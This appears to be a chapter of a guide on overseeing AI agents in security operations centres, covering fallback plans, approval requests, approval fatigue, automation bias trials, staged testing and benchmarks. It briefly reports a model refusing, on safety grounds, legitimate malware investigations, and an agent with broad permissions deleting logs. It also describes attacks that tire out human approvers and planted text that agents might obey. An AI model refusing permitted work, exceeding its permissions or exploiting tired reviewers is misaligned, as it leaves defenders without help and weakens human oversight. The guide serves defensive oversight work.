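| What fails | What happens at once | What takes over |
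|---|---|---|
| The AI stops or its verdicts become unreliable | Staff turn on the stop switch | Fixed playbooks isolate workstations for a short list of reliable detections, and analysts triage the other alerts |
| The gateway cannot reach the inventory or the log | It rejects the request and pages the on-call team | On-call staff isolate machines from the EDR console |
| The gateway itself fails | The AI cannot act, because it has no other credentials | The playbooks continue with their own credentials and caps |
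| The on-call lead does not answer | The gateway pages a deputy after ten minutes | A preapproved playbook applies a milder measure, such as blocking remote administrator logins |

The playbooks must not depend on the AI, or both will fail together. They also need to allow fewer actions than the AI is usually permitted to take, because they cannot adapt to unusual evidence. Staff need emergency accounts that still work when the identity system is down, and a phone list they can read when the network is down.

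The fallback also has to allow for more alerts reaching analysts. If the AI normally closes 61 per cent of alerts, as the Sophos system did, turning it off on a shift with 300 alerts sends about 183 back to the analysts. The centre should decide beforehand which alerts analysts will read first. The minimum priorities for critical systems can still apply, because ordinary software enforces them.

Staff may not notice that the AI has stopped, because an empty queue looks much like a quiet night. The centre can send a harmless test alert through the system every ten minutes and page someone if no verdict comes back. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testing how defence continues when AI tools fail, are under an attacker's control or give unreliable results. One such test is to turn the AI off for a shift, with extra analysts on duty, and run a practice attack.

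### What the controls cannot prevent

Suppose the script on FS-07 was a new backup tool that the IT department had forgotten to announce. The agent has a valid identity and the right role, the server is not on the protected list, and the on-call lead approves the isolation, which succeeds. Nobody can open the shared folders until 05:33. The controls all worked as designed and limited the mistake to one server and two hours, but the decision to isolate the server was still wrong.

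Overly broad permissions make this worse. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. A gateway that checked only whether the agent could write to those files would have allowed the deletion.

Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed both to read sensitive files and to use the network. Software that tracks earlier actions can block the combination, but only if somebody has written a rule for it. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. They also assume that the policy receives accurate information, which in a SOC includes an up-to-date inventory.

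Caps can also miss mistakes that happen slowly. An agent that wrongly isolates five laptops every hour never exceeds its hourly limit, yet it takes 120 offline in a day. A daily cap would catch that. No cap helps when the AI mistakes an attack for harmless activity and closes the alert, because it then sends no containment request for the gateway to check.

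## Human approval and where it fails

When the on-call lead approved the isolation of FS-07 at 03:33, the gateway logged her name and the time, but no log can show whether she studied the evidence or approved the request half asleep. Her approval protects the firm only if the request contains the information she needs to decide and she has the time and attention to use it.

### What an approval request should contain

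*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents. In 31 of them, the approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorised whatever code the script contained. An on-call lead who receives only "isolate host 7F3A" likewise sees the action but not its effect. The table shows a more useful request, with invented details.

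| Part of the request | What the on-call lead reads |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Isolate FS-07 for two hours |
| Evidence for | The script from the accounts clerk's computer is running on FS-07 and listing its folders |
| Evidence against | The script has changed no files and contacted no outside address. The agent could not check whether IT had installed new software |
| Affected systems | All shared folders. Four people are using them now, and about 150 will need them from 08:00 |
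| Uncertainty | Of the last 20 requests with this score, 14 concerned real attacks |
| Cost of waiting | An attacker could copy or encrypt more folders every minute |
| Reversal | The on-call team can reconnect FS-07 within a minute and tested this last month |

An agent that proposes isolating a machine has mostly searched for signs of an attack, so it can easily leave out evidence against one. If a script that looks malicious is really a backup tool that the IT department forgot to announce, a line about new software in the approval request gives the lead a reason to phone someone before she approves.

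Each line of evidence should link to the log entry behind it so that people can check it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Links also make checking quicker. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

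The lead also needs more choices than to approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers using Amazon's Bedrock Agents can have the agent return control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. With that option, the lead could block remote administrator logins to FS-07 and leave the folders available while she phones IT.

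### Two hundred requests in a shift

If an agent sends one analyst 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, and each takes two minutes to review properly, the reviews take 400 minutes. That leaves 80 minutes for investigations, handovers and lunch.

Requests also arrive unevenly. If they come at random, averaging 25 an hour, and the analyst does nothing else, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes before the analyst opens a request. At 29 an hour, just under the analyst's capacity of 30, the average wait climbs towards 29 minutes, which is also the average time criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's data took to reach a second machine.

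The analyst can avoid the delay by reading less. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take only 33 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the way repeated requests wear down people's scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

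Requiring approval for every verdict is even less practical. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3,000 alerts a day for large organisations. Approving 3,000 verdicts at two minutes each would take 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts.

An attacker can deliberately add to approvers' workload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker targeting a SOC might set off dozens of false alarms, then begin the real intrusion an hour later.

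### A model in which more review can be worse

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, argue that a centre shouldn't review everything even if it has enough analysts. Their model has three layers of detection. Analysts review a random share r of the resulting alerts, and the system acts on the others without review:

attacks acted on = P_D × (r × d + 1 − r)

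false alarms acted on = P_F × (r × f + 1 − r)

P_D is the share of attacks that the detectors flag (0.984), and P_F is the share of harmless events that they flag (0.143). The analyst confirms a share d of the real attacks (0.90) and a share f of the false alarms (0.05). The share r is the number of alerts that analysts can review divided by the number that arrive, capped at 1. These values give the following results.

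| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review nearly eliminates false alarms, but the analyst also dismisses a tenth of the real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that partial review works best.

Their equations don't support that conclusion. Detection is highest with no review, and false alarms are lowest with full review. Both change in a straight line as r rises, so if each missed attack and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, total harm is lowest with either no review or full review. In 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks (the simulation's 2 per cent base rate), full review misses about 20 more attacks than no review and prevents about 1,330 needless actions. Leaving aside analysts' time, full review is therefore better if a missed attack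 does less harm than about 68 needless actions, and no review is better if it does more.

If analysts become less accurate as their workload grows, reviewing some of an agent's requests can work better than reviewing all or none of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 needless requests. An analyst who reads 100 of them carefully and rejects 95 per cent stops 95, while one who skims all 200 and rejects 40 per cent stops 80. Aljumaily and colleagues keep the analyst's accuracy constant and leave fatigue to future work. They note that reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would generally work better than choosing at random. All their results come from a simulation with illustrative values, and they have not tested the model on data from a real SOC.

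### Experiments with analysts

Microsoft has tested whether an AI's verdict sways the people who check it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 security analysts from outside the company to judge 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A group of 56 saw the verdicts and reasons given by Microsoft's phishing agent, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent chose but did not know that an AI was involved.

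The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible reason. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's response | Verdict shown | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
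| Harmless, agent wrong | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row is direct evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed nearly three times as many attacks as those who did not. Correct verdicts helped, as analysts who saw them wrongly flagged 14 per cent of those harmless emails, compared with 35 per cent for the other group. The differences in the other two rows are not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's malicious verdicts, but about half of each group got the false alarms wrong, so neither group reviewed them well.

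The order of the emails, rather than the agent's verdict, may have caused part of the 29-point gap in the last row. Analysts with the agent saw the emails it had flagged before those it had judged harmless, while the control group saw them in random order. People may pay less attention towards the end of a sorted queue. Results for the 59 analysts who had the sorted queue without the verdicts would help to separate the two causes, but the paper does not report them for the emails in that row. Each analyst also judged only one such email, after being told that the agent's harmless verdicts were 95 per cent correct.

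Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, although the results suggest that analysts add a good deal of protection by checking them. Bono supports automatic closure on the grounds that analysts mostly agree with the agent and so add minimal protection. But even when shown the wrong verdict, analysts caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, and automatic closure would have caught none. Harmless emails took them about 1.8 minutes each. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes.) Checking the 20 emails that the agent called harmless in a queue would therefore take about 36 minutes, or a little over an hour for every attack caught.

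Automatic closure saves a lot of time. Bono calculates that analysts who read only the flagged emails would find 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as the control group. The figure falls to 3.1 with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate alerts with a Dropzone AI product or by hand. The manual group used AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Everyone investigated one alert about a cloud storage bucket and one about failed logins. The group with AI finished 45 per cent faster on the first and 61 per cent faster on the second, and their accuracy scores were 22 and 29 per cent higher.

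Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the Alliance, which says the company had no influence on the content. The Alliance also says the AI group was more resistant to fatigue, but two investigations are a poor test of fatigue over a whole shift. The announced results don't separate out cases where the AI was wrong, so they are not evidence about automation bias.

Analysts' everyday use of AI looks more cautious, at least in older data. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (*LLMs in the SOC*, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and eSentire supported the work. In most questions, analysts wanted help with tasks such as explaining a command or improving a piece of writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about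 4 per cent. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) describes this as a preference for evidence over answers.

A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 often lacked the evidence for a verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and the analysts could not give it confidential data. The study also used volunteer analysts, had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy.

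Microsoft's 2024 studies are now mostly of historical interest. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, administrators who used Security Copilot were about 35 per cent more accurate and 30 per cent faster, but they were not SOC analysts. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* covered live operations and linked adopting the assistant to a 30 per cent shorter time to resolve incidents, but did not show that the assistant caused the improvement.

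### Making approval a real decision

The simplest remedy is to request approval only for actions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft, in a US government consultation, recommended that agents refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. In the same consultation, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

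People may not use the extra time that fewer approval requests give them to check each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action let through about 40 per cent of those seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the unwanted actions went through, nearly all because somebody approved them.

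Security analysts might do better than these participants, and 18 prompts are far fewer than a SOC might send. The study still shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the agent was waiting. A centre should instead allow or ban routine cases beforehand, and word the remaining requests so that a wrong one is easy to recognise.

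Another remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced over-reliance in studies of AI-assisted decisions outside security. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying the AI's output can also make people rely on it too little. Bono's control group, which never saw the AI's verdict, illustrates both effects, since it missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. A centre could try to reduce both kinds of error by showing the AI's verdict after the analyst has recorded one and sending disagreements to a colleague. Bono did not test that procedure. It takes longer, so it suits serious actions that can wait a few minutes.

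Planted test cases measure whether approvers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests inserting known errors into an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. A SOC could copy Bono's method, taking a past case and reversing the verdict. The gateway would have to discard any planted request that an analyst approved, so that nothing went offline. With four planted cases among the 200 requests in each shift, an analyst would see 80 in 20 shifts. If the analyst approved 24 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 30 per cent, give or take about ten points. That is precise enough to detect serious inattention, but not a small decline in attention. The cases also have to vary, or analysts will learn to recognise them.

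A second approver helps only if the two people judge separately. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict agreed with 54 per cent of its false alarms and 88 per cent of its correct "malicious" verdicts. If two such analysts both had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, they would approve 29 per cent of the false alarms and 77 per cent of the correct verdicts. The centre would take fewer needless actions but would also block more necessary ones. To keep the two judgements independent, the second approver should start from the logs and not see the first decision.

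*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that nobody should approve output they benefit from. For instance, a manager whose bonus depends on fast response times has a reason to approve isolations quickly.

### Keeping analysts able to judge

All these remedies assume that the approver can recognise a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people who supervise AI may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to do so. None of the studies above measured this directly in security teams. The nearest evidence is research on other office work, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

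New analysts may be most at risk, because they learn what normal activity looks like by sorting routine alerts, which are the first alerts a centre hands to AI. Ten years later, they may be the senior staff who decide whether to isolate a hospital server.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. An analyst could do two investigations a week by hand, which would take two and a half hours at Prophet Security's average of 75 minutes each. A supervisor who knew the outcome of each case could compare the analyst's results over several months and notice any decline. The practice would also prepare analysts for AI outages. It is unknown how much practice is enough.

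### Full review or supervision by exception

A person can check every decision (full review) or only those that are risky, uncertain or outside the AI's limits (supervision by exception). Many practitioners are wary of giving AI the main decisions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs. A majority rejected language models for detection and incident analysis, though most valued them for reports and similar repetitive work. Over-reliance was one of their central concerns.

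The best argument for full review is that supervision by exception depends partly on the AI to flag the cases it is unsure about. If the AI is confidently wrong about an attack, no analyst reviews it. Bono's results suggest that an analyst who did review it would have a fair chance of noticing the attack, even when the AI's verdict was wrong.

However, reviewing every decision uses up the attention analysts need to review carefully. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' scores. An AI's verdict is one more output they can over-rely on. Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. In Bono's trial, analysts overruled the agent on 12 per cent of the cases it had correctly judged malicious.

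The number of decisions largely determines which approach is practical. If an agent asks to isolate a server twelve times in a shift, an analyst can review every request in an hour at five minutes each, provided the isolations can wait for review. If the AI closes 3,000 alerts a day, analysts have to supervise by exception, but they can also check a random sample for mistakes that were not flagged. Reviewing 60 closures a day takes two hours at two minutes each. If one closure in 1,000 is a missed attack, the sample will include one about every 17 days, and the analyst is more likely to notice it if the AI's verdict is hidden.

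## Testing the AI before and during use

Checking a daily sample of closed alerts reveals a mistake only after the AI has made it, perhaps weeks later, so a centre needs some evidence that the AI works before letting it close any alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited tests are not enough. It advises testing each tool in the organisation's own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

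### Six stages of testing

The table describes a sequence for an AI that will close alerts and isolate laptops. The numbers are invented. Whoever signs off each promotion should agree the real numbers beforehand, because it is tempting to relax a standard that the AI has just failed.

| Stage | What happens | What admits the AI to the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The AI judges past alerts whose outcomes staff know | It escalates all 60 past attacks and cites log entries that support its verdicts | A missed attack, which means a fix and a test on fresh cases |
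| Simulated attacks | A test team attacks a copy of the network | It contains the attacks in time and isolates no healthy server | It obeys text planted by the attackers, or takes down a healthy server |
| Shadow mode | The AI judges live alerts, but nothing it decides takes effect | Reviewers find no attacks among 3,000 alerts it would have closed | A missed attack, which joins the replay set |
| Supervised use | The AI proposes closures and isolations, and a person approves them | Later review finds no needless isolation among 50 proposals | Repeated errors of one kind |
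| Limited autonomy | The AI acts alone on one group of laptops and a few alert types | Results hold up, and the help desk reverses test isolations within minutes | A harmful action, or a reversal that fails |
| Continued sampling | The AI has its full permitted scope, and analysts review random cases | It keeps its autonomy level while errors stay within the limits | Errors above a limit, or a change to the system |

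To test the AI by replaying a past incident, engineers have to give it only the information the centre had at the time. If the threat intelligence list already contains the attacker's address, or the ticket still shows the analyst's conclusion, the AI is given the answer. Famous attacks also make poor tests. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten hacked computers, and the easiest case used the Log4j software flaw, which the models already knew. A centre should include incidents from its own files that never became public.

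A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one run of each test case isn't enough. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a vendor's guide, advises buyers to replay identical inputs and check that the verdicts match. A model that wrongly closes a particular attack alert in one run out of ten will pass a single run nine times out of ten. Ten runs would reveal the problem about 65 per cent of the time.

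Simulated attacks can show what happens after the AI acts, whereas a replay cannot, because the old logs don't change in response. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked test networks while other agents defended them. Attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time without a defender and 0 to 55 per cent with one. A defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 left none of the 15 machines in a military scenario compromised. In a company scenario, it reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent but took about two hours to detect the attacker, compared with about 20 minutes for a smaller model. A SOC running such an exercise should also count the healthy machines that the defender takes offline, since a defender that disconnected everything would stop any attack.

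Shadow mode tests the AI on the centre's real mix of alerts. Analysts handle every alert as usual without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the software records what the AI would have done and when. If the AI would have isolated the accounts clerk's computer at 03:22 and the analyst did so at 04:27, using the AI might have saved 65 minutes.

A month in shadow mode may include almost no real attacks. At 100 alerts a day, roughly the median in Prophet Security's survey, a centre would see about 15 real attacks a month if one alert in 200 is real. If one in 10,000 is real, it would probably see none. The test team should therefore stage harmless attacks on the live network during the trial.

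Once analysts start approving the AI's proposals, their approvals are weak evidence that it is right, because people tend to accept suggestions. Somebody who has not seen the proposals should review a sample of the cases afterwards. The number of cases matters more than the length of the trial. At five isolations a month, three months without an error gives only 15 cases, so the true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. Fifty cases without an error would lower that limit to about 6 per cent, which may be good enough for laptops that the help desk can reconnect in minutes, but not for servers.

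How far back an AI goes in testing after a failure should depend on the cause. If it misread the evidence, it should return to replay. If it judged the case correctly but the gateway isolated the wrong machine, engineers need to repair and retest the gateway, and repeating the replay would add little.

### Why agreement with analysts misleads

If one alert in 200 is a real attack, a tool that closes every alert is right 99.5 per cent of the time but misses every attack.

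CrowdStrike has advertised that its Charlotte AI triage tool's decisions match those of the analysts in its own managed service more than 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how little readers can learn from such a figure alone, using an example with 10,000 alerts, 50 real attacks and analysts who are always right.

| Tool | Attacks escalated | Attacks closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Agreement |
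|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 200 | 98% |
| B | 25 | 25 | 175 | 98% |
| C | 0 | 50 | 150 | 98% |
| Closes everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |

CrowdStrike's tool may well resemble A. A buyer can find out only by asking for separate figures for the two kinds of disagreement, and for the share of real attacks in the test. The buyer should also ask whether the 98 per cent leaves out alerts on which the tool gave no verdict, whether the analysts had seen its verdicts, and whether the test alerts were newer than the training data. Even then, a tool that agrees with the vendor's analysts on alerts from the vendor's customers may not do as well at another organisation.

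High accuracy can hide missed attacks in published tests too. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 97.1 per cent, but it missed one of the five attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also missed one attack, and its accuracy was only 88.6 per cent because it wrongly flagged three harmless alerts.

On another set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 scored 98 per cent and Claude 96 per cent. Claude found every attack but wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless alerts. If those rates held in a queue where one alert in 200 is an attack, Claude would still catch every attack, but its accuracy would fall to about 92 per cent, lower than that of the tool that closes everything.

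Many centres report much lower agreement than CrowdStrike. Vectra AI describes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that an AI vendor commissioned. Among teams using AI, 30 per cent put its agreement with experienced analysts at 90 per cent or more, and 44 per cent put it between 70 and 89 per cent. Low agreement is not always bad, since a tool that catches attacks the analysts miss will also disagree with them. The centre has to investigate the disagreements to find out who was right.

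### How many closed alerts to review

Suppose reviewers pick n closed alerts at random and find no attacks among them. If the true miss rate (the share of closed alerts that are attacks) is m, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

When m is small, this gives

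m ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A centre that reviews 60 closures a day would need 50 days.

Those numbers assume that the reviewers find no missed attacks. If they find one, the centre needs about 4,750 reviews to support the same claim, and if they find two, it needs about 6,300. The centre should set the sample size in advance, because reviewing until the numbers look good makes the result seem more certain than it is.

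Even an error rate below one in 1,000 may be a serious problem. In the earlier example of 8,000 closures, an error rate of one in 1,000 meant missing 16 per cent of the attacks. At a base rate of 0.01 per cent, the test is almost worthless, because a tool that closed everything would have a 74 per cent chance of showing no missed attacks in a sample of 3,000.

The centre has to test the AI on known attacks to learn what share it catches. If the AI escalates all 60 attacks in a replay, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of attacks like those, though the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results for a triage agent tested on six alerts. The reported scores imply that only four of the six needed escalation, so the agent's true miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent.

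### Sampling by alert type

A simple random sample contains mostly common alerts. In the invented example below, a centre has time for 3,000 reviews a month and finds no misses. The limits are the highest miss rates compatible with that result.

| Alert type | Closed in a month | Random sample | Limit | Sample by type | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing reports | 24,000 | 2,400 | 0.13% | 1,800 | 0.17% |
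| Failed logins | 5,700 | 570 | 0.53% | 900 | 0.33% |
| Cloud administrator changes | 300 | 30 | 10% | 300 | All reviewed |

With the simple random sample, the AI could be wrong about one in ten administrator changes, and the reviewers might easily see none of the mistakes. Sampling by type removes that gap for the same amount of work, though it raises the limit for the whole queue slightly, from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. If reviewers find misses, the centre has to weight each type's miss rate by that type's share of all closures, or the types it sampled heavily will distort the total.

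Near-identical alerts add little information. If 500 of the sampled closures come from one vulnerability scanner repeating the same scan, they amount to little more than one test. The centre can group such alerts and sample from the groups.

Reviewers also miss attacks. If they recognise only a share d of the missed attacks they look at, the limit becomes

m ≈ 3 / (d × n)

In Bono's phishing experiment, d (the chance that a reviewer catches an attack) was 0.54 for analysts who saw the AI's wrong verdict and 0.83 for those who worked without AI. At those values, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 5,600 reviews with the verdict visible and 3,600 with it hidden. A centre can estimate its own d by planting known attacks in the sample. Reviewers will also flag some harmless closures, so a senior analyst should investigate each flagged case before counting it as a miss.

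### Measures for ranking, investigation and response

A single score for the whole AI would combine mistakes that need different fixes. The table lists separate measures that could be used instead and shows how they apply to the clerk's case.

| Function | Measure | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Share of known attacks closed or left unread | Whether an analyst read the 03:12 login alert in time |
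| Ranking | Calibration for each alert type | How often night logins with the same score were attacks |
| Investigation | Share of the necessary evidence found | Whether the AI retrieved the EDR record of the script |
| Investigation | Share of statements that a log entry supports | Whether the log shows the script listing shared folders |
| Response | Needless actions per 100 actions | Whether the AI isolated a healthy computer |
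| Response | Share of necessary actions that were late or missing | Whether it ended the attacker's sessions before the attacker reached FS-07 |

The share of containments that take longer than a set limit is a more useful measure of lateness than average response time. If the AI contains nine attacks in two minutes each and the tenth in five hours, the average is about 32 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times.

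A correct verdict can also rest on bad evidence. For each problem a model had to find, Wang and colleagues therefore gave one point for discovering it, one for sufficient evidence and one for the right cause. They scored the repair plan separately, for correctness and completeness. All 23 models did better at finding problems than at planning repairs, with GPT-5.5 scoring 70.7 per cent and 36 per cent respectively. Most plans failed because they were incomplete. A model would suggest ending a malicious process, for instance, but leave out replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business service still worked.

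### What the public benchmarks test

Public benchmarks can help a centre choose which models to try, provided their tasks resemble its work. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malicious programs running on a test system and 588 about threat intelligence reports. An answer counted only if the model chose every correct option and no wrong ones. The models of 2025 scored about 23 to 34 per cent on the first set and 43 to 53 per cent on the second, far above random guessing. Those scores are now out of date, but the limitation of the multiple-choice format remains. SentinelOne argues in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that this format turns defenders' tasks into exams. A model that picks the right option from a list may still fail to find the relevant log.

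For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and had models search a database of 57 log tables for evidence. The 589 test questions ask for facts such as which account an attacker used. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains a useful intermediate finding. In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, at 0.606, compared with 0.293 for GPT-4o. In a separate test, removing the alert tables lowered GPT-4o's average from 0.26 to 0.21, so part of its success depended on other tools having detected the attack. Every question concerns an attack, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognise a harmless alert.

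Models do far worse without an alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no hints, and asked for the exact times of malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Claude reached that level for five of the 13 tactics, and the other models reached it for none.

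The security vendor Simbian developed the test. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a larger run with 11 models, none of which passed. Simbian claims 95 per cent accuracy for its own product in customers' networks, according to SecurityBrief US. That claim has the same weakness as the 98 per cent agreement, and Simbian benefits commercially if models appear to perform poorly without a product around them. Its benchmark is still a useful warning against relying on a model to find attacks that no other tool has detected.

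ALERT-BENCH, from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, is the benchmark closest to everyday triage and contains 1,247 alerts from one four-day attack scenario. Every existing approach in the study missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. In the researchers' own design, a separate model checks each proposed verdict, and a challenge to it, against the evidence and requests another round of searches if something is missing. This design missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but the same team built both the test and the winning system, and the test doesn't measure performance in other attack scenarios.

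*SecRespond* tests AI models on the work that follows a break-in. The models examined a copy of each hacked computer's disk together with the security product's alerts, then wrote reports and a repair plan. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts. No model found every problem and planned every repair for any of the ten computers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best averages, at 79 per cent for finding problems and 65.7 per cent for planning repairs. The three language models that did the grading were also among those tested. The models only wrote the plans, so the scores don't show whether carrying them out would have interrupted a business.

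Few benchmarks compare AI with human analysts, which makes it hard to judge whether a score is good enough. SIR-Bench does, using its team's estimates of how experienced analysts perform under time pressure. According to Vectra AI, the agent tested detected 97.1 per cent of real attacks, compared with an estimated 85 to 90 per cent for analysts, and correctly rejected 73.4 per cent of false alarms, compared with an estimated 70 to 80 per cent. But the team tested only its own agent, and the benchmark's 794 cases came from 129 incident patterns, so many of them resemble one another.

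Vectra AI also points out that no benchmark yet compares the commercial products that centres buy. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and a vendor may pair the same model with better or worse searches, so a centre still has to run its own replay.

### When to test again

A new model can do worse than its predecessor on some incidents even if its average score is higher. In *SecRespond*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 79 per cent for finding problems, slightly above Opus 4.6's 78.2 per cent. But on a Windows server that attackers had entered by guessing passwords, it scored 59.9 per cent, against 77.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also refused, on safety grounds, every attempt to investigate a malicious software package that spread as a worm, and Wang and colleagues left that case out of its average. Counting the refusals as zero, as a SOC relying on the model would have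 to, would lower its average to 71.1 per cent.

The ALERT-BENCH results suggest that the way a system gathers and checks evidence can drastically change its miss rate. A centre should therefore also repeat at least part of the tests after each change to the software around the AI model.

| Change | Example of what can go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model refuses some investigations | Full replay, then shadow mode beside the old version |
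| Prompt | An instruction to write shorter summaries removes evidence against an attack | Full replay |
| Tool | A new isolation tool identifies machines by network address | Simulated attacks, including requests the gateway should reject |
| Data source | A renamed log field makes every search return nothing | Replay with the new data, including failed searches |
| Attack pattern | Attackers begin using the company's own remote-support software | New replay cases and a simulated attack |

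These changes include changes to the AI's spending limit, because a lower limit may stop an investigation early. The effect is hard to predict, so a centre should test at the limit it will use. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget was a weaker predictor of success in security log investigations than in hacking challenges.

Engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 60 cases may end up with a prompt that works only on those cases. They should reserve some incidents for the final decision only. The centre should also add new attacks to the replay set over time, but if it replaces the whole set at once, it can no longer compare one version of the AI with another.

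The AI can get worse even if nobody changes it. When a company opens an office abroad, logins from that country become normal, and a model that learned from last year's alerts may flag all of them. Such drift often appears first in simple counts. If the AI normally closes 60 per cent of login alerts and this week closes 85 per cent, somebody should investigate before the random sample turns up a missed attack. Other signs are more failed searches, a change in the spread of confidence scores, and analysts reopening more alerts.

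### When the vendor changes the model without notice

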